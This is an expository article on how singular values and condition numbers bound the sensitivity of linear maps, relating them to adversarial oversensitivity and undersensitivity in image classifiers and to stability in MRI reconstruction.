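# Singular values, condition numbers and adversarial robustness in linear and neural models

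## What does it mean for a model to be too sensitive, or not sensitive enough?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, in which a change too faint for a person to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one. Researchers have also documented the opposite fault, in which an image changes so much that people label it differently but the classifier does not. Both faults concern how much the output changes when the input changes. For linear models, this can be described exactly using the singular values of a matrix (how strongly it stretches certain input directions) and its condition number (the strongest stretch divided by the weakest). Neural networks are not linear, so finding out how much of their behaviour these quantities explain depends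 partly on experiments.

### Inputs, perturbations and gain

A model here is a function f that takes a vector, or list of numbers, and returns another vector. For a grey-scale image, the input x lists the brightness of every pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are 28 by 28 pixels, so x has 784 entries. A digit classifier returns ten scores, one for each digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. In a linear model, each score is a weighted sum of the pixels, usually plus a constant. A neural network chains many such sums, with simple nonlinear steps in between. Training adjusts the weights to make the answers fit a set of labelled examples.

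A perturbation is a vector δ, usually small, added to the input x so that the model receives x + δ instead. Its size depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes limits on these two norms as the most popular constraints in work on adversarial attacks.

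The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank perturbations differently. Take an image of three pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.6). Brightening only the first pixel by 0.3 gives δ = (0.3, 0, 0), which has size 0.3 under both norms. Brightening all three pixels by 0.2 gives δ = (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.2 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.35. The one-pixel change is therefore larger under ℓ∞ but smaller under ℓ2. For a uniform change, the gap between the two norms grows with the number of pixels. A shift of 0.1 in every pixel of an MNIST image has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8. A claim that a model withstands "small" perturbations therefore means little without the norm and the limit on it, which is written as ε in the literature.

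Sensitivity in a direction, or gain, is the size of the output change divided by the size of the input change that caused it:

gain = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

If a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the scores by 0.5, the gain is 5. Even for a linear map, the gain varies a good deal with direction. *Matrix norm*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Boyd and Lall, gives the example of a matrix with two inputs and three outputs whose rows are (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6). An input step of length 1 along (0.620, 0.785) changes the output by 9.53, while one along the perpendicular direction (−0.785, 0.620) changes it by 0.514. These are the largest and smallest singular values of the matrix, and the gain in every other direction lies between them. In a neural network, the gain also depends on the starting point x and the length of the step, because the function is nonlinear.

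### Oversensitivity

A model is oversensitive when it responds strongly to an input change that should not matter. The best-known case is the adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that the model's answer changes although the true label does not. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network correctly labels a photograph "panda" but mislabels a second photograph that looks identical to a person.

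Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the effect for deep networks and named it. They took a correctly classified image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest perturbation, in ℓ2 norm, that would make the network output that label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. They showed altered pictures that AlexNet, then a leading network for classifying photographs, labelled "ostrich" whatever the originals had been. The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 per pixel, less than two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

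The direction of these perturbations matters much more than their size. Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. For a small digit-recognition network, an average distortion of 0.058 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise about five times as strong caused errors on only 5% of the images. Testing with noise alone would have made the network seem quite robust.

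The effect also appears in models much simpler than deep networks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the demonstration of adversarial examples for linear spam filters to 2004. In the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, a linear classifier failed completely at an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as for the small network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues on these grounds against treating the problem as a flaw specific to deep networks. Linear algebra is therefore a reasonable place to look for at least part of the explanation.

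### Undersensitivity

A model is undersensitive when it responds little or not at all to an input change that should matter. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave the name "invariance-based adversarial example" to an input altered so that its true label changes but the model's answer does not. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give an example in which changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into what people read as a 5, but an undersensitive classifier labels both images 3.

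The definition of Jacobsen and colleagues covers more than one sense in which a model's answer can stay the same. In the loosest sense, the predicted class stays the same, but the scores behind it may change. In a stricter sense, all the scores stay the same, so the output is identical for the two images. The definition also allows for cases in which the values at some intermediate layer are already identical.

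Jacobsen and colleagues point out that, with no limit on the size of the change, the two kinds of adversarial example differ only in the choice of starting image. Suppose people see a dog in some image and the model labels it "goose". If we started from a nearby photograph of the dog that the model labels correctly, the model's answer has changed but the true label has not, which is oversensitivity. If we started from a photograph of a goose that the model also labels correctly, the true label has changed but the model's answer has not, which is undersensitivity.

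For this reason Tramèr and colleagues put a limit ε on both. Without a limit, one could trivially attack the image of an 8 by finding any ordinary digit of another class that the classifier misreads as an 8 and calling the difference between the two images a perturbation. But the limit rules out some of what Jacobsen and colleagues wanted to study, which was how much an image could change before the scores changed at all.

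### What ought to matter

Both definitions depend on which changes "should matter", and the function f does not determine this. Researchers therefore refer to an oracle, an idealised source of true labels, usually approximated by a human labeller. Jacobsen and colleagues call a perturbation semantic if it changes the oracle's label and a nuisance if it does not, as is typically the case when the whole picture is shifted. To approximate the oracle, Tramèr and colleagues showed altered digits to a group of people and counted the true label as changed when more than 70% of them agreed on a new one. In their formal definition, the oracle can also label an image unreadable, so scribbling over a digit does not count as changing its class.

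Human judgement is slow and expensive, so most research uses a norm instead and assumes that the label stays the same if δ is small enough. This assumption is safe for very faint changes but fails for larger ones, because a norm measures how much an image has changed, not what the change depicts. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. For comparison, they added random noise of exactly the same norm to the original photograph, which only made it grainy.

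A better measure of distance would not easily solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance under which every input lies closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one could label every new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

Neither low gain nor high gain is a fault in itself. A good classifier has to ignore most changes to an image, including changes of lighting and background and small movements of the object. A linear digit classifier that computes ten weighted sums of 784 pixels must ignore some changes, because there are at least 774 independent directions in which the input can change without affecting any score. This may do no harm, but it is a problem if a change along those directions turns a 3 into a 5. High gain can be useful because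 a model that separates 3s from 5s needs to respond to the strokes that distinguish them. Anyone with access to the model can compute its gain, but calling that gain too high or too low also requires judging whether the model should respond to changes in that direction.

### Scores, labels and margins

How much a change in the output matters depends on the task. In regression, the model predicts continuous quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature in twenty cities. In classification, it picks one of a fixed set of labels. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that in regression the complete output vector is of interest, so any change in it changes the answer. In classification, only the order of the labels' scores matters, and the predicted label depends only on which score ranks first.

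The margin is the gap between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score. Suppose a three-class model gives one image the scores (5, 1, 0), a margin of 4, and another the scores (2.1, 2.0, 0), a margin of 0.1. If a perturbation lowers the top score by 0.1 and raises the runner-up by 0.1 in both cases, only the second image's label changes, although both output vectors moved by the same amount. Adding 10 to every score moves the outputs much further but changes neither label.

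So a classifier with high gain in some direction does not necessarily have an adversarial example there, and one with low gain can still fail on an image with a small margin. Gain translates directly into regression error, but classification error also depends on the margin.

### Training for robustness, and measuring it

Standard accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly as they are. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the worst perturbation within the limit ε. The main method for raising robust accuracy is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated as a problem with two layers:

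minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct label of x, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's output gets further from y. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. In practice the attack repeats a small step. Each step computes which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss, applies the nudge, and brings the result back within the ε limit if necessary. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the altered image its original label.

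Standard and robust accuracy can differ greatly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, under ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, or about 0.03 per colour value. A network with ordinary training has a standard accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The top-ranked model, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, has a standard accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The robust figures are upper estimates, because evaluators usually cannot compute the worst perturbation exactly and have to rely on the strongest attacks they have. The robust accuracy of one defence on the list fell from 18.50% under the standard attacks to 7.40% when evaluators tried further ones.

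Robust accuracy counts an answer as correct if it matches the original label y everywhere within ε of x, which makes sense only if every image in that region deserves the label y. Tramèr and colleagues work out what happens when some don't. If ε is smaller than the distance from a given 3 to the nearest genuine 5, the training target is correct, but the model may remain oversensitive to harmless changes larger than ε, such as a slight shift of the digit. If ε is larger, the region contains the 5, and a model that answers "3" throughout is scored as fully robust even though it is wrong about the 5. Reducing oversensitivity has then made the model undersensitive, because the norm doesn't match human judgement. Linear algebra suggests that the map itself could also cause this, when its strongest and weakest gains are so far apart that no overall rescaling brings both into a reasonable range.

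## How do singular values bound the smallest and largest response of a linear map?

The largest and smallest gains of a linear map have exact values that depend only on its matrix. A linear model computes f(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A has one column per input and one row per output, and b is a constant vector. Adding a perturbation v to the input changes the output by A(x + v) + b − (Ax + b) = Av, so the change doesn't depend on x or b. Doubling v also doubles Av, so the gain ‖Av‖/‖v‖ depends only on the direction of v. We can therefore find the largest and smallest gains by considering only vectors of length 1, which form the unit sphere.

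The extremes are the smallest and largest singular values of A:

σ_min‖v‖ ≤ ‖Av‖ ≤ σ_max‖v‖ for every v

All lengths here are ℓ2 norms. Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, notes that σ_max is the smallest constant for which the upper bound holds, and σ_min is the largest for which the lower bound holds. The inequality also applies to the difference between two inputs, so two inputs at distance 1 have outputs between σ_min and σ_max apart.

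The matrix A = ½[[1.01, 0.99], [0.99, 1.01]] makes a convenient example. Its rows are (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505), so each output is roughly the average of the two inputs. Raising both inputs together raises both outputs by the same amount, while raising one and lowering the other almost cancels out. For three steps of length 1, the results are:

| Input step v | Output change Av | Gain |
|---|---|---|
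| (1, 1)/√2 ≈ (0.707, 0.707) | (0.707, 0.707) | 1 |
| (1, −1)/√2 ≈ (0.707, −0.707) | (0.00707, −0.00707) | 0.01 |
| (1, 0) | (0.505, 0.495) | 0.707 |

The singular values of A are 1 and 0.01, and the first two steps are its right singular vectors. Every other direction has a gain between 0.01 and 1, but trying three steps does not prove this. One standard proof uses calculus, and the other uses a factorisation of the matrix.

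### Derivation by the Rayleigh quotient

It is easier to work with the square of the gain, which has its maximum and minimum in the same directions. Because the squared length of any vector w is wᵀw, the squared gain is

‖Av‖² / ‖v‖² = vᵀAᵀAv / vᵀv

where ᵀ denotes the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. This ratio is the Rayleigh quotient of AᵀA. On the unit sphere the denominator is 1, so the problem is to maximise vᵀAᵀAv subject to vᵀv = 1.

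The method of Lagrange multipliers handles the constraint. Picture standing at the point of the sphere where the squared gain is highest. No small step along the surface can raise it, so its gradient, the direction of steepest increase, has no component along the surface and must be parallel to v. The gradient of vᵀAᵀAv is 2AᵀAv and that of vᵀv is 2v, so for some number λ, the Lagrange multiplier,

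AᵀAv = λv

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of AᵀA with eigenvalue λ. The same reasoning applies at the lowest point and at any other stationary point, so the stationary points are exactly the unit eigenvectors of AᵀA.

Multiplying both sides by vᵀ gives vᵀAᵀAv = λvᵀv = λ. The squared gain at each stationary point therefore equals the corresponding eigenvalue, so no eigenvalue is negative. The squared gain is continuous on the unit sphere, so it has a maximum and a minimum there. Both occur at stationary points, so they are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of AᵀA, and their square roots are σ_max and σ_min. Multiplying by ‖v‖ extends the result to vectors of any length, which proves the bound.

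An eigenvector with an eigenvalue strictly between the two extremes is a saddle point of the gain. The gain rises as the input turns from it towards the most sensitive direction and falls as the input turns towards the least sensitive one.

For the example matrix, AᵀA has rows (0.50005, 0.49995) and (0.49995, 0.50005), and its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.0001. With only two inputs, one can check this without Lagrange multipliers. Every unit vector has the form (cos θ, sin θ), and substituting it gives

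‖Av‖² = 0.50005 + 0.49995 sin 2θ

This peaks at 1 when θ is 45 degrees, the direction of (1, 1). It falls to 0.0001 at 135 degrees, which lies on the same line as (1, −1). At θ = 0 it is 0.50005, whose square root is the 0.707 in the table.

### Derivation by the singular value decomposition

The Rayleigh quotient locates the extremes. The singular value decomposition, or SVD, also gives a simple formula for the gain in every direction in between. It writes the matrix as a product of three others:

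A = UΣVᵀ

U and V are orthogonal matrices, so their columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Multiplying a vector by an orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects it without changing its length. Σ has the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are the right singular vectors, or input directions, and the columns u₁, u₂, … of U are the left singular vectors, or output directions. The map sends each input direction to the matching output direction, scaled by the corresponding singular value, so Avᵢ = σᵢuᵢ.

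Balasubramanian and colleagues use the SVD to find the extreme gains of square matrices with no null space, and Engineering LibreTexts' *Relationship to Matrix Norms* gives much the same proof for rectangular ones. Take a unit vector v and let z = Vᵀv. Then

‖Av‖ = ‖UΣVᵀv‖ = ‖ΣVᵀv‖ = ‖Σz‖

U drops out because it does not change the length of anything it multiplies. Vᵀ does not change lengths either, so z is also a unit vector, and as v runs over the whole unit sphere, so does z. For a matrix with d inputs, what remains is

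‖Av‖² = σ₁²z₁² + σ₂²z₂² + … + σ_d²z_d², where z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d² = 1

The weights zᵢ² are never negative and add up to 1, so the squared gain is a weighted average of the squared singular values and lies between the smallest and largest of them. The vector v₁ attains the upper bound because it puts all the weight on σ₁, and v_d attains the lower bound in the same way. Nonzero multiples of these vectors attain the same bounds. If several singular values tie for largest or smallest, any nonzero linear combination of their right singular vectors attains the corresponding bound.

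Each zᵢ is the cosine of the angle between v and vᵢ. In the example, (1, 0) lies at 45 degrees to both right singular vectors, so both weights are ½ and the squared gain is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.0001 = 0.50005, as before.

The two derivations agree because the right singular vectors of A are the eigenvectors of AᵀA. Substituting A = UΣVᵀ into AᵀA gives VΣᵀΣVᵀ, because UᵀU = I. The columns of V are therefore eigenvectors of AᵀA, with eigenvalues σᵢ².

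The weighted average also implies that a much wider range of directions has high gain than very low gain. In the example, turning 6 degrees away from the most sensitive direction lowers the gain from 1 to about 0.99, but turning 6 degrees away from the least sensitive direction raises it from 0.01 to about 0.1. The gain rises this much in the second case because the σ₁² term is larger than the rest of the sum even when its weight is only 1%.

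With more inputs, the singular values can form groups. Boyd and Lall, in *Singular Value Decomposition*, give a matrix with four inputs, four outputs and singular values 10, 7, 0.1 and 0.05. Any input change in the plane of v₁ and v₂ has a gain between 7 and 10, and any change in the plane of v₃ and v₄ has a gain between 0.05 and 0.1. Boyd notes in *IntroToLinearDynamicalSystems-Lecture17* that all four directions have nonzero gain, but for some purposes an engineer might count only two, because noise could mask the output from the plane of v₃ and v₄.

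U and V cancel because the response is measured in the ℓ2 norm; a rotation can change a vector's size under other norms. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm of the input still gives an upper bound, though usually a looser one. If no entry of v exceeds ε in absolute value, then ‖v‖ is at most ε√d, so the output changes by at most σ_max ε√d. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels, this bound is 28 σ_max ε.

### The image of the unit sphere

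The SVD also describes the shape that results when A acts on every point of the unit sphere. Suppose for now that A is square and all its singular values are positive. The output Av has the coordinate yᵢ = σᵢzᵢ along each left singular vector uᵢ. Since the squares of the zᵢ add up to 1,

(y₁/σ₁)² + (y₂/σ₂)² + … + (y_d/σ_d)² = 1

This is the equation of an ellipsoid, a stretched or flattened sphere, whose semi-axes point along the uᵢ and have lengths σᵢ. In Boyd and Lall's description, Vᵀ first rotates the sphere onto itself so that the right singular vectors line up with the coordinate axes. Then Σ stretches or shrinks it along each axis, and U rotates the result into its final position. The ellipsoid's farthest points from the centre are at distance σ_max, and its nearest are at distance σ_min.

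In the two-input example, A maps the unit circle to an ellipse that extends 1 unit from the centre along (1, 1) and 0.01 units along (1, −1). The ellipse is 100 times as long as it is wide, and this ratio is the condition number. The input and output directions coincide here because A is symmetric and has positive eigenvalues, but in general U and V differ.

If a matrix has more outputs than inputs, the ellipsoid cannot fill the output space. The matrix with rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), whose gains range from 0.514 to 9.53, maps the unit circle to an ellipse that lies in a plane in three-dimensional space. Stanford University's *Singular Values and LMIs* (2001) describes the ellipsoid as degenerate whenever the map cannot reach some outputs. The smallest gain is still above zero here, because both input directions change the output.

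### When the smallest gain is zero

With fewer outputs than inputs, some input changes must have no effect at all. One of Boyd and Lall's examples in *Singular Value Decomposition* is a rigid body pushed by three thrusters. The inputs are the power supplied to each thruster, the outputs are the two components of the total force, and the matrix has rows (−1, 0, −1) and (0, 0.5, −0.5). The singular values are 1.4668 and 0.5904, which might suggest that every change in power alters the force with a gain of at least 0.5904. But lowering the first thruster by one watt and raising the other two by one watt each changes the force by

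(1, 0) + (0, 0.5) + (−1, −0.5) = (0, 0)

The direction (−1, 1, 1) is in the null space of the matrix, and the smallest gain is zero.

The list of two positive singular values is misleading because it comes from the compact, or thin, SVD, which keeps only the positive singular values and their vectors. The number of these values is the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions in which the output can move. The full SVD also includes the right singular vectors that span the null space, and their singular values are zero. Boyd warns his students of "a lot of confusion" over whether a singular value can be zero. Vershynin avoids the problem by counting one singular value per input dimension, so σ_min is zero for any matrix with fewer rows than columns. The inequality σ_min‖v‖ ≤ ‖Av‖ holds for every v only under this convention.

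When A has rank r, less than the number of inputs d, the compact list leaves out the zero singular values, so its smallest entry σ_r is not a lower bound on the gain in every direction. In the weighted average, the weights z₁², …, z_r² on the positive singular values add up to 1 only if v has no component in the null space. Otherwise the remaining weight falls on zeros. The gain is still at least σ_r for directions perpendicular to the null space, and for any other v, ‖Av‖ is at least σ_r times the length of v's component perpendicular to the null space.

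A linear digit classifier that maps 784 inputs to ten scores has at most ten positive singular values. Its null space therefore has at least 774 dimensions, and moving the input along any direction in that space doesn't change the scores. Training can change which directions are in the null space, but it can't reduce the space below 774 dimensions.

An imbalance between the number of inputs and outputs can affect a matrix's gains more than its individual entries do. Vershynin studies random matrices with N rows and n columns, where N is larger than n and the entries are independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1. When both N and n are large, the singular values lie roughly between √N − √n and √N + √n. A matrix with 100 inputs and 10,000 outputs should therefore have gains between about 90 and 110, nearly the same in every direction. Its transpose, with 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs, still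 has a largest gain of about 110, but its smallest gain is zero because its null space has at least 9,900 dimensions.

Square matrices can also have a null space. Rounding the entries of the example matrix to one decimal place moves each by 0.005 and gives ½[[1, 1], [1, 1]], which sends (1, −1) to zero. The rounded matrix has singular values 1 and 0, so its condition number is infinite. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* that this is true of low-rank matrices. Boyd and Lall show that, for a square matrix, σ_min is the distance to the nearest matrix with a null space, where the distance between two matrices is the largest singular value of their difference. In the example that distance is 0.01, and no matrix with a null space is closer than the rounded one.

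### The gain in a random direction

The bounds describe the best and worst directions, but a perturbation may have no particular aim. Suppose v is a random unit vector, with every direction in d dimensions equally likely. No right singular vector is then favoured over another, so the weights z₁², …, z_d² all have the same average. They add up to 1, so that average is 1/d. Putting it into the formula for the squared gain gives

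mean of ‖Av‖² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_d²)/d = ‖A‖_F²/d

Here ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A. That sum equals the sum of the squared singular values because both equal the trace of AᵀA, which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also the sum of its eigenvalues. The mean squared gain is therefore easy to compute without an SVD. For the matrix with rows (1, 2), (3, 4) and (5, 6), the squared entries add up to 91, so the mean squared gain is 91/2 = 45.5 and the root-mean-square gain is about 6.7.

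The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate the Frobenius norm of a matrix that takes a lot of computation to write out. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, use it on the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives that approximates a neural network near one input. They draw random vectors on the output side, which has fewer dimensions. This works because transposing a matrix doesn't change its Frobenius norm. They also prove that, for any matrix, the variance of a squared-norm estimate from one random vector is less than twice the square of the true value. Averaging over 200 vectors therefore keeps the typical error below 10%. In their training runs on handwritten digits, even one random vector per image, with images in batches of 100, gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation.

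The root-mean-square gain falls further below σ_max when fewer directions have high gain. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) measure this for network Jacobians by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest squared singular value. They call the average of this ratio over a dataset the effective rank. For a single matrix, the ratio e is 1 if only one singular value is positive and r if all r positive singular values are equal. The root-mean-square gain is σ_max√(e/d).

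For a linear digit classifier, e is at most 10 and d is 784, so the root-mean-square gain is at most about 11% of the largest gain. The ratio is below 4% if a single direction accounts for nearly all the gain. Random noise is therefore a much weaker test of such a classifier than a perturbation of the same length in the worst direction.

Testing random directions is also a poor way to detect low gain. In the two-input example, the mean squared gain is 0.50005. Replacing the smaller singular value, 0.01, with zero gives the matrix a null space but lowers the mean only to 0.5.

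## Why does a high condition number force a choice between two failures?

Balasubramanian and colleagues argue that a high condition number, κ = σ_max/σ_min, creates an "inescapable compromise". They consider a regression model f(x) = Ax, where A is square and has no null space. Multiplying A by a positive constant scales every gain equally, so it doesn't change κ. If σ_max is held near 1, as one might want in a robust model, σ_min is near 1/κ, and the model hardly responds to some input changes. If σ_min is held near 1 instead, σ_max is about κ, and the model responds too strongly to other changes.

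The two-input matrix A = ½[[1.01, 0.99], [0.99, 1.01]] has κ = 100. Multiplying it by 10 or 100 changes its response to an input step of length 0.1 as follows:

| Matrix | σ_max | σ_min | Output change, step along (1, 1) | Output change, step along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 10A | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100A | 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

If the ideal gain is 1, the middle row has one gain ten times too high and the other ten times too low. More generally, suppose a task requires every gain to lie between a and b. A multiple cA meets the requirement only if cσ_min ≥ a and cσ_max ≤ b, and such a c exists exactly when κ ≤ b/a. A task that tolerates gains from 0.1 to 10 can use 10A, whose gains are exactly at those limits. If the range is 0.5 to 2, κ can be at most 4, so no multiple of A works, since A has κ = 100.

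### Proportional changes

The condition number also limits how much the output can change as a proportion of its size. Feng and colleagues give the bound as

(1/κ) · ‖δx‖/‖x‖ ≤ ‖δy‖/‖y‖ ≤ κ · ‖δx‖/‖x‖

where y = Ax and δy = Aδx. It follows from applying the singular-value bounds once to the perturbation and once to the input itself. For the upper end, ‖δy‖ is at most σ_max‖δx‖ and ‖y‖ is at least σ_min‖x‖, so dividing one by the other gives a factor of σ_max/σ_min = κ. For the lower end, ‖δy‖ is at least σ_min‖δx‖ and ‖y‖ is at most σ_max‖x‖, which gives 1/κ.

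The relative change in the output reaches the upper end of its range only when the input lies along the least sensitive direction and the perturbation along the most sensitive one. For x = (1, −1), the perturbation δx = (0.01, 0.01) is a 1% change. The matrix A maps x to (0.01, −0.01) and δx to (0.01, 0.01), so the output moves from (0.01, −0.01) to (0.02, 0), a change of 100%. Swapping the two directions gives the lower end. With x = (1, 1) and δx = (0.01, −0.01), the output is (1, 1) and changes by only 0.01%. Replacing A with 100A changes neither percentage.

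The bound requires a model with no added constant, since a constant could bring y close to zero whatever the matrix. It also requires σ_min to be above zero. A linear digit classifier with 784 inputs and ten scores has an infinite κ, so the upper bound places no limit on the proportional change in its scores. Using the nonzero condition number doesn't help, because an image close to the null space produces scores near zero, where even a slight change is proportionally large.

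Feng and colleagues conclude from the bound that improving the condition number makes a network more robust to adversarial noise. For a classifier this doesn't follow. Suppose the two outputs of A are the scores of two labels. Their difference is

y₁ − y₂ = 0.01(x₁ − x₂)

so the model picks the first label whenever x₁ is greater than x₂. The identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged and has κ = 1, follows exactly the same rule. The two classifiers therefore agree on every input and have the same adversarial examples, although one has a condition number 100 times higher. The direction to which A responds most strongly, (1, 1), raises both scores equally and can never change the label. Whether penalising κ during training helps real networks is a matter for experiment.

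### Choosing a different matrix

The compromise is unavoidable only if the matrix can be rescaled but not replaced. An orthogonal matrix changes no lengths, so all its gains are 1 and κ = 1. Any square matrix A = UΣVᵀ has an orthogonal counterpart UVᵀ, which keeps the input and output directions but sets every gain to 1. In the two-input example, this counterpart is the identity matrix. Feng and colleagues mention orthogonal neural networks, which are trained under a constraint that pushes the condition numbers of their weight matrices towards 1.

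In regression, the effect of such a replacement on accuracy depends on the relationship the model is supposed to learn. If the correct output is Ax, the identity matrix makes wrong predictions because it exaggerates the effect of a change along (1, −1) by a factor of 100. But in that case A was never undersensitive, because it responds to that change exactly as much as it should. If the correct relationship has similar gains in all directions, A is a poor model of it and the task doesn't require keeping it.

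So the model can't avoid the compromise when the task fixes a high κ and the weak directions still carry information it has to get right. This is clearest when A describes a measuring instrument and the model has to infer what was measured from the instrument's readings.

### Recovering a signal from measurements

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, study methods that reconstruct an image x from measurements y = Ax + e, where e is noise. A depends on the instrument, so the designer of the method cannot choose a better-conditioned matrix. In sharpening a blurred photograph, A may have a high condition number but no null space. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), shorter scans take fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so A has a null space. In the paper's example, an image of 256 by 256 pixels (65,536 in total) is reconstructed from a quarter as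 many measurements, which leaves a null space of 49,152 dimensions.

The two-input matrix acts as a small blur, since each output is roughly the average of the two pixels. In the signal (0.707, 0) only the left pixel is lit, and in (0, 0.707) only the right one is. These signals are 1 apart along the weak direction, but their measurements, about (0.357, 0.350) and (0.350, 0.357), are only 0.01 apart. To tell the signals apart, a method has to turn that difference of 0.01 back into a difference of 1.

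In general, let two signals x and x′ be a distance D apart and their measurements a distance η apart, and let a method Ψ recover each signal within τ. One can get from x to x′ by going first to Ψ(Ax), then to Ψ(Ax′), and finally to x′. The outer two steps are at most τ long, and the whole route is at least as long as the straight line, so

D ≤ τ + ‖Ψ(Ax) − Ψ(Ax′)‖ + τ

The two reconstructions are therefore at least D − 2τ apart, while the measurements are only η apart, and the gain of Ψ between them is at least

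(D − 2τ)/η

The argument does not require Ψ to be linear, so it applies to neural networks as well as matrix inverses, and it still holds with more training data or a larger network.

In the blur example, D = 1 and η = 0.01, so perfect recovery needs a gain of at least 100. The exact inverse of A has this gain, since its singular values are 1 and 1/0.01. A more cautious method could leave the average of the two pixels as measured and multiply the component of y along the weak direction by some smaller number s. Without noise, it recovers both signals with an error of 0.5 − 0.005s. Substituting this error for τ gives a minimum gain of exactly s, so the method has no more gain than its accuracy demands. The last column shows the error when noise of length 0.01 pushes the measurement of one signal towards that of the other:

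| Gain s in the weak direction | Error without noise | Error with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At s = 0 the method ignores the weak direction and always returns the midpoint of the two signals. At s = 100 it recovers both signals exactly when there is no noise, but here the noise makes it return the wrong one. Noise of length 0.005 is enough to move either measurement to the point halfway between them. No method can then tell which signal produced the measurement, so its error is at least 0.5 for at least one of them. Amplifying the measurements afterwards would amplify the noise too. A better instrument could help if it strengthened the signal more than it increased the noise.

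The theorem of Gottschling and colleagues uses a single number η to limit both the recovery error and the gap between measurements, so the minimum gain becomes (D − 2η)/η, or 98 in the example. They also assume that Ψ is continuous, which lets them prove the same bound at every measurement in some small ball around Ax. Their theorem also covers inconsistent methods, which recover x well but turn the measurements of a similar image into something quite different. For these methods, D is the distance from x to that wrong reconstruction.

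Gottschling and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with three networks that reconstruct images from about 17% of a full set of MRI measurements. All three were trained on the same images, but the first was given noiseless measurements, the second slightly noisy ones and the third very noisy ones. The first network was the most accurate and the least stable, and the third was the least accurate and the most stable. This agrees with the theorem, but adding noise is only one way to train for stability, and the experiment doesn't establish how much accuracy would have to be lost with a better method.

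They also ask whether harmful noise has to be carefully aimed. They prove that noise with a positive probability density everywhere causes instability with a probability above zero, but that probability could be tiny. They can bring it arbitrarily close to 1 with Gaussian noise whose mean has length at most η, but that mean could point in the harmful direction. An experiment gives stronger evidence that aiming is unnecessary. Gaussian noise with a mean of zero made an MRI network called DeepMRI-net remove a feature from an image, and the result still looked realistic.

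### False details from a stable method

Lowering a reconstruction method's gain does not rule out hallucinations. Gottschling and colleagues use this term for realistic-looking details that are absent from the true image, and they show that even a perfectly stable method can produce them.

Suppose Ψ has a gain of at most L between any two measurements, and recovers x + x_det, an image x with an added detail x_det, to within δ. Suppose also that the detail barely affects the measurements, so that ‖Ax_det‖ ≤ δ. If Ψ is given the measurements of x alone, with noise of length up to δ, its input differs from the measurements of x + x_det by at most 2δ, so its output differs by at most 2Lδ. The reconstruction therefore lies within (1 + 2L)δ of x + x_det, even though the true image doesn't contain the detail.

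In the blur example, let x be (0, 0.707) and let the "detail" be the change from x to (0.707, 0), which has length 1. Suppose δ = 0.01 and L = 5. If a method recovers (0.707, 0) to within 0.01, then when the true signal is x, its output is still within 0.11 of (0.707, 0), so its error is at least 0.89. The method is undersensitive because removing the detail changes the measurements too little to bring the output close to x.

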